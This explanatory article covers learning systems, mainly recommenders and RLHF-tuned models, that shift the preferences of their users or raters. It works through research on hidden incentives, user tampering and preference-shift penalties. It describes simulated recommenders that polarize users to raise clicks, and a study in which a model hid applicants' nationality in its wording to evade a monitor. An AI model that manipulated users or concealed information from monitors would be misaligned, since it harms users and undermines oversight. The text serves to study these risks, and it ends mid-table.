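# Systems trained on human feedback that change the people who give it

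## What it means for a learning system to change the people who rate it

A recommender system is software that chooses which items to show a person, such as videos, news stories or books. Engineers usually train it to predict or increase clicks, viewing time or ratings. Companies tune chatbots in a similar way, using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users and judgements from paid raters. Anyone whose clicks, ratings or approvals help to train or select a system is an *evaluator* of that system, whether or not they know it.

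A system that learns from people's reactions can change the people who rate it, so the standard they apply can shift. Reading the same newspaper every morning for a year, for example, changes a reader somewhat. The system can therefore earn a better score either by doing its job better or by ending up with evaluators who are easier to please.

### The feedback loop

Suppose the owners of a news app score its recommender on clicks. The system shows a reader a headline, and the app logs a 1 if the reader taps it or a 0 if the reader scrolls past. A training program then slightly adjusts the numbers inside the system so that headlines like the ones readers tapped come up more often. The next morning, the cycle repeats with the adjusted system, and the reader may have changed slightly too.

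The training program works from the log, which doesn't record what the reader believed or wanted before the headline appeared. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that a system could therefore overwrite a user's preferences completely and still be "performing well" by the standard measures, as long as the user stayed engaged.

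In *reinforcement learning*, a system tries actions and a program adjusts it towards those that earn more reward. Chatbot developers use a version called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate or compare a language model's answers, the developers usually fit a second model that predicts those ratings, and training then pushes the language model towards answers with high predicted ratings. This is the same loop as in the news app, except that people give judgements instead of clicks. A familiar failing of such models is *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Flattery can earn a high rating from someone who already liked it, so sycophancy alone is not evidence that the system has changed anyone.

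### Four ways a click rate can rise

Suppose the news app has 1,000 readers, who each see the same number of headlines and tap on 10% of them. Six months later, the figure is 12%. The company's dashboard shows this as an improvement, but at least four things could have caused it.

The app may have improved by putting news of train strikes at the top of the screen for readers who commute. Their interests haven't changed, but they now find what they were looking for sooner.

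A rise in clicks is fairly weak evidence that people want what they click on, because they click on plenty of things they would rather not have clicked on. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) observe that many users seem to regret the time they spend on online platforms, and they attribute the problem to inferring what people want from what they do. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a Stanford-led study which found that the "For You" feed on X counts outrage as interest and fills with posts that provoke it. Users can click out of anger without holding a false belief or having acquired a new taste.

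Or the app may have misled its readers. A headline that promises a scandal gets taps from people who want to read about one, and the log records those taps but not any disappointment that follows. *Unknowable Manipulators* (Albanie, Shakespeare and Gunter, 2017) describes how a group of companies seeking advertising revenue during the 2016 US election found by trial and error that targeted fake political stories were extremely good at drawing clicks, and then produced as many as they could. The learners in that case were people running businesses, but Albanie and colleagues conjecture that even a comparatively simple feed algorithm could arrive at the same strategy if it had the same objective.

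Perhaps the readers themselves have changed. Someone who gets a crime story every morning may come to follow crime, worry about it, and tap on more stories about it. Experiments support a small part of this. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, cite work by Pennycook and colleagues on the illusory truth effect, in which exposure to a fake news story makes people judge it more accurate. Krueger and colleagues only presume that those people then want more such stories.

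The click rate may instead have risen because the mix of readers changed. Suppose that 800 of the original 1,000 were casual readers who tapped on 8% of headlines and 200 were devotees who tapped on 18%, for an average of 10%. The app fills up with angry political stories, and 500 of the casual readers leave. The remaining 500 readers keep their old habits, but the click rate is now 12% because devotees make up a larger share of them. The app also collects 40% fewer clicks in total, so a company that scored its system on total clicks would have judged the same change a failure.

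Krueger and colleagues use the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for a change in a learner's inputs that the learner's own behaviour causes. The term covers both changes in individual readers and changes in who the readers are. A real rise in clicks probably has several of these causes, and the click rate alone can't separate them.

### Rewards now and rewards later

Whether training can teach a system to change its readers depends partly on how far ahead the training counts rewards. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gives the textbook definition in his essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*: a reinforcement learner learns a policy, that is, a rule for choosing actions, which maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards. Written out, the sum is

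r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later and so on, and γ (the discount factor) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the later rewards count. With γ at 0 only the immediate reward is left. A learner trained that way is *myopic*: it gets no credit for anything its actions bring about afterwards.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose the app can lead with either a transport story or a lurid crime story. The transport story has a 12% chance of a click and doesn't change the reader's tastes, so the chance stays at 12% on every later day. The crime story has only an 8% chance today, but it gives her a taste for crime news that raises the chance to 20% on every later day. A myopic learner should choose the transport story, because only today's click counts. For the same reader and stories, a learner with γ = 0.9 should choose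 the crime story, which is worth 1.88 over an unlimited run of days, against 1.2 for the transport story.

Albanie and colleagues describe the feed problem as one in which the *state* of the system includes an estimate of the user's mental state and the *actions* are pieces of content. An action can move the user from one state to another, so changing the user's mind is one of the options available to the system.

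Myopic training removes the incentive for that move, but it does not stop the system from changing readers. If the crime story had also been more likely to get a click today, a myopic learner would have chosen it and the reader would have acquired the same taste. Carroll and colleagues argue against relying on myopia as a safeguard because myopic recommenders can also influence users in systematically undesirable ways. They also note a growing trend towards optimising long-term engagement, typically with reinforcement learning.

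### The worry in its original form

Writers on AI safety have also described the problem without reference to feeds or clicks. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *User maximization*, a wiki entry last edited in March 2016, describes an AI that chooses its policy to maximise the probability that the user's instructions are carried out. If the instructions are fixed before the AI acts, it can raise that probability only by doing good work. If the user gives them along the way, the AI can also raise it by influencing what the user asks for. In Yudkowsky's words, "you've just told the AI to optimize the user". An AI that is supposed to produce a wedding cake on request could bake one, or could get the user to ask for toast. Yudkowsky's companion entry, *User manipulation*, argues more generally that an AI has, by default, an incentive to steer users or programmers whenever pursuing its goal involves them.

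In *Optimisation in manipulating humans*, Stuart Armstrong observes that an AI instructed to "satisfy human preferences" can change what the instruction refers to if it can change humans. It could create what he calls an engineered fanatic, a person remade to hold whichever values the AI can most easily satisfy. This manipulation might be detectable, because a small rescaling of the AI's reward would make different values the easiest to satisfy and so produce a different fanatic, whereas an honest process of learning someone's values shouldn't be so sensitive. The test fails for a yes-man, who agrees to anything the AI suggests, because many different rewards would lead an AI to create one. The yes-man is surely more relevant to a system that learns from approval, since a rater who approves of everything raises the system's score more than a rater with any particular opinion.

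Krueger and colleagues extend the argument to training on human feedback, where a system could improve its performance by making people's preferences easier to satisfy.

The argument so far is about objectives, and it shows that changing a person can count as a solution to the problem as the designers specified it. Whether a given system reaches that solution depends on how much influence it has over people and on whether the benefit of changing them can affect its training.

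### Russell's claim about social media

In 2017, Albanie and colleagues argued that the next generation of feed algorithms could learn to manipulate users. Russell said in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) that this was already happening. He argued that the way to maximise clicks is to change users' preferences so that the users become more predictable, and he added that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click on.

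An app can get more taps from a reader whose interests are easier to predict. Suppose a reader is equally interested in five subjects but is in the mood for only one each morning. An app that can show her a single headline, without knowing her mood, will get a tap about one time in five. If she comes to care about only one subject, the app can get a tap nearly every time.

The mechanism is coherent, but Russell's evidence for it is thin. He states in his essay that content-selection algorithms will "learn to manipulate humans to make them more predictable", citing a 2019 *Wired* article that he co-wrote. He was more careful in an interview for the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?* (2022), where he said that the algorithms have learned to change people "at least according to the mathematical models that we've built", and that researchers cannot access the social media companies' records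 that would settle the matter. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) treats the general problem as a possibility. He writes that a machine "may" gradually mould a person's preferences to make them easier to satisfy, and compares this to what culture and propaganda already do. Carroll and colleagues, including Russell, wrote in the same year that the extent to which undesirable and manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice "has yet to be measured".

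There is also reason to doubt that the mechanism has much effect in an ordinary feed. Showing people what they already like brings an immediate reward, whereas changing what they like is slow and uncertain, and a learner with noisy data may never get a clear enough signal that doing so increased its reward. How much a system on a real platform does of each is an empirical question, and research on related ideas has not produced a clear answer. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, call the evidence for those phenomena mixed and note that almost every paper seems to use different definitions.

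### Four questions to ask of every case

Russell's claim contains several assertions, and it is easy to mistake evidence for one of them for evidence for all. They come apart into four questions:

1. Did people change?
2. Did the change raise the system's score?
3. Did the system acquire the behaviour because of that rise?
4. Does it plan the change?

A change in people's average preferences between two dates cannot show that the system changed them. The average may have moved because some people dropped out, and tastes drift anyway. To make a convincing case, researchers need to follow the same individuals and estimate how their preferences would have changed without the system. Carroll and colleagues use as their baseline how preferences would evolve under a recommender that picks items at random, as an approximation to having no recommender.

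A real change in the people who rate a system can leave its score unchanged or lower it. If a feed makes readers gloomier about the world, they might tap on more bad news, or they might delete the app.

Even if the changed readers do tap more, the system may have learned to show gloomy headlines for an unrelated reason. Perhaps bad news had the highest click rate from the first day, before any reader had changed, and the later gain played no part in the training. To find out, a researcher could train the same system twice, once with the delayed gain counted in the reward and once without, and check whether it learns to show gloomy headlines only when the gain is counted. That is easy enough in a simulation and close to impossible for an outsider looking at a commercial platform. If the platform's operators try several versions and keep the one with the most clicks after three months, they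 select for the delayed gain even if each version was trained only on immediate clicks.

Saying that a system plans to change people is a stronger claim still. A system that plans has some model of how its outputs will change the reader, and chooses outputs for that effect. Trial and error needs no such model. A table of headline types and their average rewards can come to favour headlines that change people, even though it contains no description of people. The distinction matters in practice because a system that plans could look for another way to cause the same change if its designers block the first. A system could also plan to change people and fail.

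Whether a change was bad for the person is a separate judgement. Russell says in the interview that reading the *Financial Times* changes your preferences too, and that nobody would want a rule against it. He adds that people don't usually resent a feed that has pushed them towards extreme views, since by then they think the new views are right. Their satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that the change was good for them.

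*An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (Rystrøm, 2023) is one of the few attempts to test a claim like Russell's on commercial data. Rystrøm analysed Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018 with a metric called Barrier-to-Exit, which is meant to capture how difficult it is for a user to change preferences. Among users whose preferences had changed by that metric, the barrier grew over time, and the growth was highly statistically significant. This is what one would expect if Amazon's recommendations were making people easier to predict. But the analysis excludes users whose preferences didn't change, Amazon's catalogue and customers changed enormously over those twenty years, and a rising trend cannot by itself identify the recommender as the cause. The result is therefore only indirect evidence about whether people changed, and it is no evidence about whether the change earned Amazon's system a better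 score or whether the system learned anything from it. Rystrøm also stresses how hard it is to build a good measure of "difficulty to change preferences", and calls for more such measures.

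## When learning algorithms pick up an incentive to shift their own users

Researchers use the term *user tampering* for a recommender's policy of changing its users' preferences to raise later rewards. Myopic training, which sets the discount factor γ to zero, should prevent it. To test this, Krueger and colleagues built a crude simulation of a news feed and two tiny environments in which a learner can do better later by accepting a worse score now. Ordinary myopic learners almost never took this opportunity, but many started to when the researchers added a standard tuning procedure, even though the rewards were unchanged.

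### Who the users are and what they click on

Much of machine learning theory assumes that data come from a fixed source that the learner's output doesn't affect. Auto-induced distributional shift (ADS) breaks that assumption because the learner itself changes the data. A crash predictor trained only on summer data may do badly on snowy roads, but that isn't ADS, because the predictor didn't cause the snow.

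*Covariate shift* is a change in P(x), the mix of users x who turn up. When casual readers abandon an app full of angry politics, P(x) changes even if nobody's tastes do. *Concept shift* is a change in P(y | x), the chance that a given user x clicks on a given kind of article y. It happens when a reader acquires a taste for crime news.

Neither kind is bad in itself. A system that warns drivers of imminent collisions is supposed to change its own data, because drivers who heed the warnings crash less. The change is a problem when, for example, a recommender scored on accuracy improves its score by driving away readers who are hard to predict, instead of predicting them better.

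### Present, revealed and pursued

In Krueger and colleagues' terminology, an incentive for some behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve the learner's performance. If some readers are harder to predict than others, the incentive to drive them away is present whichever training algorithm is used. An incentive is *revealed* if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would learn to act on it more often than chance, and *hidden* if it wouldn't. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it does behave that way.

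A model's final test gives a familiar example of a hidden incentive. The model would score better if it were trained on the test questions, but engineers keep those questions out of the training data, so it can't learn to exploit them.

An incentive can be revealed to a learner without the learner pursuing it, which makes real systems hard to diagnose. If a recommender doesn't shift its users, the incentive may be hidden from it, or the incentive may be revealed but the recommender may have too little data to work out which headlines drive people away. Krueger and colleagues therefore made their two tests so simple that any learner to which the incentive is revealed should learn to pursue it. They call them unit tests, after the small checks that programmers run on single pieces of code.

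Hiding an incentive is also weaker than forbidding the behaviour, which may still occur incidentally. Krueger and colleagues often prefer hiding the incentive to having a system that works to keep people's preferences fixed. People change their minds in response to good arguments, and a recommender shouldn't try to stop them.

### A guessing problem with a side effect

The supervised learning test has no inputs, only two numbers to guess, y₁ and y₂. At each step the learner guesses both and is penalized by the squared error. y₂ always comes from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. y₁ comes from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance sσ², where the state s is either 0 or 1, so it is noisy when s is 1 and exactly 0 when s is 0. In both states the best guess for the current step is (0, 0).

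The side effect is that the learner's guess sets the next state. If it guesses more than 0.5 for y₂, then s will be 0 at the next step and y₁ will be perfectly predictable. (The paper's introduction swaps the two targets; this is the version in its description of the experiment.)

Guessing just above 0.5 instead of 0 raises the expected squared error by about 0.25 on the current step and lowers it by σ² on the next. A learner that gives the next step full weight should therefore guess just above 0.5 whenever σ² is greater than 0.25, while a learner that only reduces its current error should settle on 0. Guessing above 0.5 is a bit like deliberately making a poor recommendation that leaves the audience easier to predict later.

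The baseline learner used stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the guesses slightly after each step to reduce the latest error. It passed because its guesses stayed near 0.

### A game against one's own last move

The reinforcement learning test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the agent's opponent is its own previous move. The agent can't observe that move, but its reward depends on it:

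| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| **Defected last time** | −1/2 | −1 |
| **Cooperated last time** | 1/2 | 0 |

In either row, defecting earns 1/2 more than cooperating. But cooperating adds 1 to the next step's reward, whatever the agent does then. An agent earns 0 per step if it always cooperates and −1/2 if it always defects. If the agent gave later rewards a weight of γ, cooperating would be the better choice when γ was above 1/2.

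The agents in the test had γ = 0, so they should defect. Defection is the good result here because cooperation stands in for the behaviour the designers want to avoid, which is giving up some reward now to bring about a more favourable state later. A learner fails if it cooperates more often than it defects.

Each agent's policy was a single number that set its probability of defecting. The researchers trained it with REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that adjusts the probability of an action according to the reward that follows. The agents correctly learned to defect.

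### What population-based training adds

Engineers usually run a training algorithm with several settings, compare the results and continue with the best. *Meta-learning* automates this kind of search. The ordinary training algorithm becomes the *inner loop*, and an *outer loop* uses its results to determine how the learning should proceed.

Krueger and colleagues mostly used population-based training (PBT), which Jaderberg and colleagues introduced in 2017. PBT trains many learners in parallel, in this case each in its own copy of the environment. After every T steps (the *interval*), it ranks the learners, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly perturbs settings such as the learning rate. Copying a learner includes its parameters, so PBT passes on learned behaviour as well as settings.

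The inner loop was unchanged, with γ = 0 and the same reward table, but large populations often failed both tests. Failure was more common with larger populations (the researchers tried 10, 100 and 1,000 learners) and with shorter intervals. A large population is more likely to contain a few learners that do unusually well by cooperating, and a short interval gives PBT more chances to copy them. The starting policies were random, so about half of the agents in the game would have begun by cooperating more often than not.

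The obvious explanation is that PBT operates on a longer timescale than the inner loop. An agent's reward at the end of a ten-step interval reflects a move it made earlier in the interval, so PBT can favour agents whose earlier moves improved their state. *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, an earlier workshop paper by Krueger, Maharaj, Shane Legg and Jan Leike, refers in its title to the outer loop's score as a "meta-objective".

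A longer timescale can't be the whole explanation, because agents also cooperated when T was 1 and PBT ranked them after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that PBT also responds to a correlation between an agent's current and previous moves. An agent that is cooperating now probably cooperated on the previous step too, which would put it in the bottom row of the table. Among agents that stick to one move, cooperators score 0 and defectors score −1/2. Selection on a single step's reward will therefore favour the cooperators, even though any agent would raise its reward on that step by switching to defection.

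The paper illustrates this with five agents, no inner loop and T = 1. All five cooperate and score 0. Then agent A switches to defecting and scores 1/2, because its last move was cooperative, and PBT copies A over agent B. On the next step B scores 1/2 for the same reason, but A scores −1/2 because its last move was a defection. PBT copies B over A, which makes no difference because both already defect. If we follow the same rules one step further, A and B both score −1/2 while the other three still score 0, so PBT starts to replace the defectors with cooperators.

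To test the explanations separately, the researchers looked for algorithms with only one of the two properties. They replaced PBT with an outer loop that ran REINFORCE on the total reward over the last T steps. The new loop produced cooperation only when T was greater than 1, so a longer timescale is enough to reveal the incentive without PBT's copying.

### Cooperation without an outer loop

For the correlation, the agent used Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action and usually picks the one with the higher estimate. With γ = 0, the estimate is just the average immediate reward the action has earned. The agent had no outer loop, and it acted at random 10% of the time.

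If both rows of the table came up equally often, defection would average 0 and cooperation −1/2, so the agent would defect. But when an agent usually repeats its last move, most of its cooperation follows cooperation and earns 0, while most of its defection follows defection and earns −1/2. The averages therefore mix the effect of the action with the effect of the state in which the agent tends to take it.

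This can produce a cycle. While the agent is mostly cooperating, its occasional random defections tend to earn 1/2, which raises the estimate for defecting. When that estimate overtakes the one for cooperating, the agent defects repeatedly and earns −1/2 each time after the first, which lowers the estimate again. In the runs that failed, both estimates hovered around −0.07 and the agent cooperated about 80–90% of the time.

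Three of the five runs in the paper's main text failed in this way, but only 10 of the full set of 30 in the appendix did. The researchers also made failure more likely by giving each agent one invented memory, of a defection that followed a defection and earned −1/2, and by fixing the starting state as "cooperated". Without that kind of initialisation, the agents always learned to defect. The failures persisted when the researchers extended the runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000. So a learner with γ = 0 and no outer loop can settle into behaviour that sacrifices immediate reward, but the experiment gives little reason to expect this often.

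### A simulated news feed

Neither unit test has any users in it. The third environment has ten types of reader and ten types of article. Each type of reader has a *loyalty*, which determines how often readers of that type turn up, and a set of *interests*, which determines what they tend to click on. At each step the simulation draws a reader, the recommender puts one type of article at the top, and the reader clicks on something. The simulation then updates the reader's type in two ways:

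- new loyalty = old loyalty + 0.03 × the type's interest in the top article
- new interest in the top article's topic = old interest + 0.003, after which the simulation rescales all of that type's interests to a fixed overall size

The loyalty rule represents self-selection, in which people come back more often if they like what they see. The interest rule stands in for the illusory truth effect and assumes that seeing a topic always makes a reader more interested in it. Because of the rescaling, when interest in one topic rises, interest in the others falls.

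The recommender was a small neural network that learned to predict clicks. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with 20 recommenders in each, once with population-based training (PBT) and once without. Every 10 steps, PBT replaced the least accurate recommenders with copies of the most accurate. It didn't tune any settings in this experiment, so any effect must come from the copying.

Accuracy rose faster with PBT. The mix of readers and their interests also changed faster, and the interests moved further overall. The user base typically collapsed to a single type of reader after a few hundred steps.

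That collapse is very weak evidence about real news apps. Krueger and colleagues state that the shift occurs "by construction". Under the loyalty rule, a type of reader that happens to get articles it likes turns up more often, so the recommender gets more practice at pleasing that type. This can happen without any incentive to shift the users. The experiment can only test whether PBT adds to a shift that would happen anyway.

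Even this comparison is hard to interpret, because a recommender that learns faster will put appealing articles at the top sooner. Appealing articles raise loyalty, so better predictions alone could account for some of the faster shift. The researchers also compared the two set-ups at equal accuracy. Below about 60% accuracy, the shift was smaller with PBT than with ordinary training, and above 60% it was larger. They take this to mean that only relatively strong learners can pick up on the incentive. That may be right, but a more uniform user base is also easier to predict, so two recommenders with the same accuracy may differ in skill. Comparing them at equal accuracy therefore doesn't fully isolate the effect of the incentive.

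In the simulation, the pattern holds as long as the initial mix of readers is roughly even and their loyalty changes faster than their interests.

### Rotating the learners

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called *context swapping*, which keeps the outer loop but rotates N learners through N copies of the environment. Each learner moves to a different copy after every step, in a fixed order. If a learner cooperates in one copy, the benefit goes to the next learner to arrive there instead. Because PBT ranks the learners against one another, helping the next arrival lowers a cooperator's own chance of being copied.

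For this to work, N has to be larger than the interval, so that no learner returns to the same copy before the next round of selection. The copies also mustn't affect one another. That would be hard to guarantee on a social network, where users in different groups talk to each other.

In both unit tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training, and every Q-learning run passed. Context swapping worked less well for small populations with short intervals. With 10 learners and T = 1, agents still cooperated as much as 20% of the time.

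The method failed in the news feed environment. Combined with PBT, it made no significant difference to the speed or extent of the shift, and without PBT it mainly hampered learning. The researchers think it suits this environment poorly because the copies of the environment diverge, so the best recommendations for one population of readers may be wrong for the next. This failure matters more than the successes for anyone running a recommender, since the news feed is the only one of the three environments with anything resembling users.

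### Myopia in other settings

A learner can have an incentive to influence people even if its horizon is a single step. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) gives clickbait as an example. A clickbait headline brings a higher reward now but leaves the reader disillusioned with the app, which lowers later rewards. A recommender with a one-step horizon will always choose the clickbait, while one with a longer horizon can learn to avoid it. YouTube became interested in longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

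A short horizon removes the incentive for influence that takes several steps or is rewarded only later. But *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* concludes that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to eliminate every incentive to influence people, and adds that it is often unclear whether a system is myopic.

Some of the disagreement with Krueger and colleagues is about the word "incentive". Under the 2024 definition, an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy changes how the person's preferences evolve, compared with a system that does nothing. This includes influence that is only a side effect. In the clickbait example, the reader's disillusionment lowers the recommender's later score, so Krueger and colleagues would count it as a side effect of maximising immediate clicks. The reader is worse off under either definition. In a simulation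 by Carroll and colleagues, a myopic recommender also pushed users' preferences towards one spot, though less strongly than one trained with reinforcement learning.

Farquhar, Varma, Lindner and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to judge synthetic loan applications in two steps. The model first rewrote the application without the applicant's nationality, while a monitor penalised any mention of it, then decided from the rewritten text alone. The researchers designed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to encode nationality in how favourably it described the applicant's finances. It didn't learn to do this when training credited each step only with its own reward.

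The hidden code came back when the researchers had a frozen model finish the task and used its decision as the score for the rewriting step. The training was still myopic in form, but that score contained information about what happened afterwards. PBT does something similar in the prisoner's dilemma when it ranks agents on a reward that depends on their earlier moves. The loan experiment doesn't change anyone, so it bears only on how easily delayed consequences can get back into myopic training.

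### A/B tests as an outer loop

Commercial platforms have outer loops too, and people run most of them. A company retrains its recommender, adjusts the settings, tries the new version on some of its users (an A/B test) and keeps it if its metrics improve. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) argues that repeated training and tuning might push systems towards long-term manipulative strategies that raise profits, even if each model optimises only a short-term metric and nobody uses reinforcement learning. This argument is based on how selection works, and no published experiment seems to have treated A/B testing as the outer loop and checked whether it reveals an incentive to change users.

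The unit tests give reasons to expect both more and less of the effect. A three-month A/B test that keeps the same users on the same version resembles the outer loop that summed rewards over an interval, and that loop did lead to cooperation. But a company might compare only a handful of versions over several months, whereas PBT failed the tests most often with large populations and frequent selection. PBT also copies a winner's learned parameters directly, while an engineer who carries over only the winning settings and retrains has less control over what the next version learns.

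The selection pressure from one A/B test is therefore probably weak, and nobody knows how much it adds up to over years of tests. The equivalent of context swapping here would be to reassign users to different versions every day, so that no version benefits from the users it has changed. But companies run long tests partly to find out whether a new version gradually drives people away, and daily reassignment would hide that too.

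## Recommenders that plan ahead, tested on simulated users

A company that wants people to keep using its app for months can train its recommender with reinforcement learning (RL) and a discount factor close to 1, instead of relying on A/B tests to pick the versions that keep them. This training rewards any change in a user's tastes that brings in more clicks later. Two research groups trained recommenders this way on simulated users, and in both cases the recommenders learned to shift the users' preferences.

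### From a recommendation to a later click

A *causal influence diagram* shows which variables in a decision problem affect which others. Squares stand for decisions, diamonds for rewards and circles for everything else, and arrows run from causes to effects. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) presents one for a media recommender. In the simplest version, the recommender picks an article using its *state*, a record of what the user has recently seen and clicked on. The user's response updates the record, and a click earns the recommender a reward.

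Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that this version leaves out one cause of users' clicks, their actual interests and opinions, which the recommender can't observe. Suppose two students, Alice and Bob, have clicked on the same three articles about politics at their university. Alice clicked because politics interests her, and Bob because his friends were in the photos. The recommender has identical records for them, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The diagram therefore needs another circle for the user's interests and opinions, and an arrow from each recommendation to the user's opinions at the next step, because what people read can change what they think.

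A recommendation can now lead to a reward by two routes:

- recommendation → click → reward
- recommendation → user's opinions → later clicks → later reward

Designers want the recommender to use the short route, but long-horizon RL rewards a click in the same way whichever route produced it.

There is an *instrumental control incentive* on the user's opinions if the arrows form a path from a decision through those opinions to a reward. There is an *instrumental goal* only if the recommender can also change the opinions in a way that raises its expected reward, which the arrows don't show.

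Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering *learnable* for a recommender that has an instrumental goal to affect the user's opinions at some step. They say a recommender *exploits* user tampering if, in at least one state, its recommendation differs from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on preferences.

This definition of exploiting leaves out side effects, such as the fear that crime stories cause when a recommender shows them only to get clicks today. It also covers behaviour that few people would object to. For example, a recommender might hold back a dull science article because it could put a reader off science. This meets the definition because the recommender would choose differently if articles couldn't change the reader's interests.

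### Why it isn't reward tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans classify user tampering as transition tampering. In RL, the *transition function* gives the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and user tampering changes the chance that the user clicks, which is part of the recommender's environment. They don't classify it as tampering with the *reward function*, the rule that turns outcomes into rewards, because a click earns one point both before and after. One argument for calling it reward tampering is that the user decides whether a recommendation earns anything, and Tom Everitt and colleagues suggested in 2021 that social manipulation might belong in that category.

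This distinction rules out some remedies. Several proposed fixes for reward tampering work only if the states the system observes contain no information about the hidden quantity. For a recommender, the record of clicks would have to contain no information about the user's interests, so the system couldn't learn what to recommend. Another fix scores recommendations against a fixed model of what the user liked at the start. That might remove the incentive to change the user's interests, but a user who became interested in politics on her own would keep getting the feed of someone who wasn't.

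### Three news sources and five users

To see whether a learner would exploit user tampering, Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a feed with a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing news source. An episode consists of 30 recommendations to one user, with a reward of 1 for each click. Each of the five users starts with a certain chance of clicking on an article from each source:

| User | Left-wing source | Centrist source | Right-wing source |
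|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Moderate left | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Centrist | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Moderate right | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Strong right | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Only one rule changes these numbers. When a left-wing user gets a right-wing article, the simulation multiplies her chance of clicking on left-wing articles by a random factor that averages more than 1, but the chance can't exceed 0.75. Right-wing users react to left-wing articles in the same way, and the centrist never changes. The rule was inspired by a finding by Christopher Bail and colleagues that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization.

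The recommender used Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.999. Kasirzadeh and Evans consider the deep neural-network form of the algorithm more practical at industrial scale, but they chose the basic form because it provably converges on the best policy. A deep learner might have converged on a harmless policy even if tampering earned more reward. After training, they ran the policy for 10,000 evaluation episodes with each user.

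With the two left-wing users, the policy went through three phases:

1. In roughly the first quarter of the episode it showed mostly centrist and left-wing articles, and the responses gave away what kind of user it had.
2. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing articles, which these users rarely click on.
3. In the second half it showed mainly left-wing articles, to users who had become more likely to click on them.

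It did the reverse with right-wing users. The centrist mostly got centrist articles.

The middle phase increases total clicks because it comes early. Suppose each right-wing article raises the strong-left user's chance of clicking on left-wing ones by 20%. Showing her a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one loses 0.3 clicks on average, but it raises her chance of clicking on later left-wing articles from 0.4 to 0.48, so four of those articles make up the loss. Four right-wing articles bring her to the cap. A recommender that showed those four first and then only left-wing articles would average about 20 clicks in 30 steps, compared with 12 for one that showed only left-wing articles.

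Kasirzadeh and Evans didn't train a second recommender in a world without the polarization rule, which is the comparison their own definition requires. The centrist user provides part of that comparison, since the policy doesn't recommend the unpopular articles when they have no effect. The same three phases also appeared with users who weren't in the training set, including some more extreme than any of the original five.

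This Q-learner stores only a table of estimated values for each recommendation in each state, and a state is just a count of articles shown and clicked on, even though the sequence looks as if it came from something that understands people.

Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the learned policy with a crude baseline that recommends at random for the first third of the episode and then sticks with whichever source has done best so far. The baseline earned about as much reward as the learned policy. They find this worrying, because the learner converged on tampering in every retraining run even though less manipulative policies did nearly as well. But about three of the baseline's ten random recommendations will come from the opposing side, so it also polarizes its users and then benefits from the polarization. A rule that never showed opposing articles to partisans would have been a better test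 of how much tampering adds to the reward.

### What people would have come to like anyway

Kasirzadeh and Evans knew how their simulated users' opinions changed because they had programmed those users. A company has only its logs, but Carroll and colleagues developed a way to use such logs to estimate, before deployment, how a new recommender would affect people's preferences.

The researchers train a neural network on sequences of what users saw and what they chose. Given a user's history, the network estimates her preferences at the next step, and a fixed formula converts that estimate into a prediction of what she will choose. Training adjusts the network until its predictions match the choices in the data. To forecast a new recommender's effect, they let it pick some items, sample a choice from the network's prediction, add the items and the choice to the history, and repeat.

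Carroll and colleagues assumed this formula, in which the chance of choosing an item rises exponentially with how well it fits the user's preferences. Without some such assumption, it would be very hard to infer a user's preferences from choices alone. They found that the estimates held up fairly well when the formula was somewhat wrong.

A forecast doesn't show whether a change is a bad one. Instead of defining bad changes, Carroll and colleagues define a few "safe shifts" that they are willing to trust, and flag policies that lead somewhere else. They use two: the user's preferences stay as they were at the start, or they develop as they would under a recommender that picks at random. The distance from a safe shift is

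D = Σₜ E[xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·sₜ]

where xₜ is the item the user chooses at step t, uₜ is her preferences at that step, and sₜ is the preferences she would have had under the safe shift. The product xₜ·uₜ measures how much the item engages someone with preferences uₜ. If a reader picks a crime story that is worth 0.9 to her now but would have been worth 0.2 to her otherwise, that step adds 0.7.

The formula counts only items the user chose. If the app shows her only crime and she gradually loses interest in science, the formula may barely reflect the loss. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that it can also penalise a change for the better, because any list of safe shifts will be incomplete.

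They tested the method on simulated users whose preferences are directions on a circle. The users start at around 130°. Under a random recommender they tend to drift towards 80°, while the RL recommender drove them towards 270°. This table gives the total engagement under each policy, measured against the users' current preferences and against the two safe shifts:

| Policy | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations | Sum |
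|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
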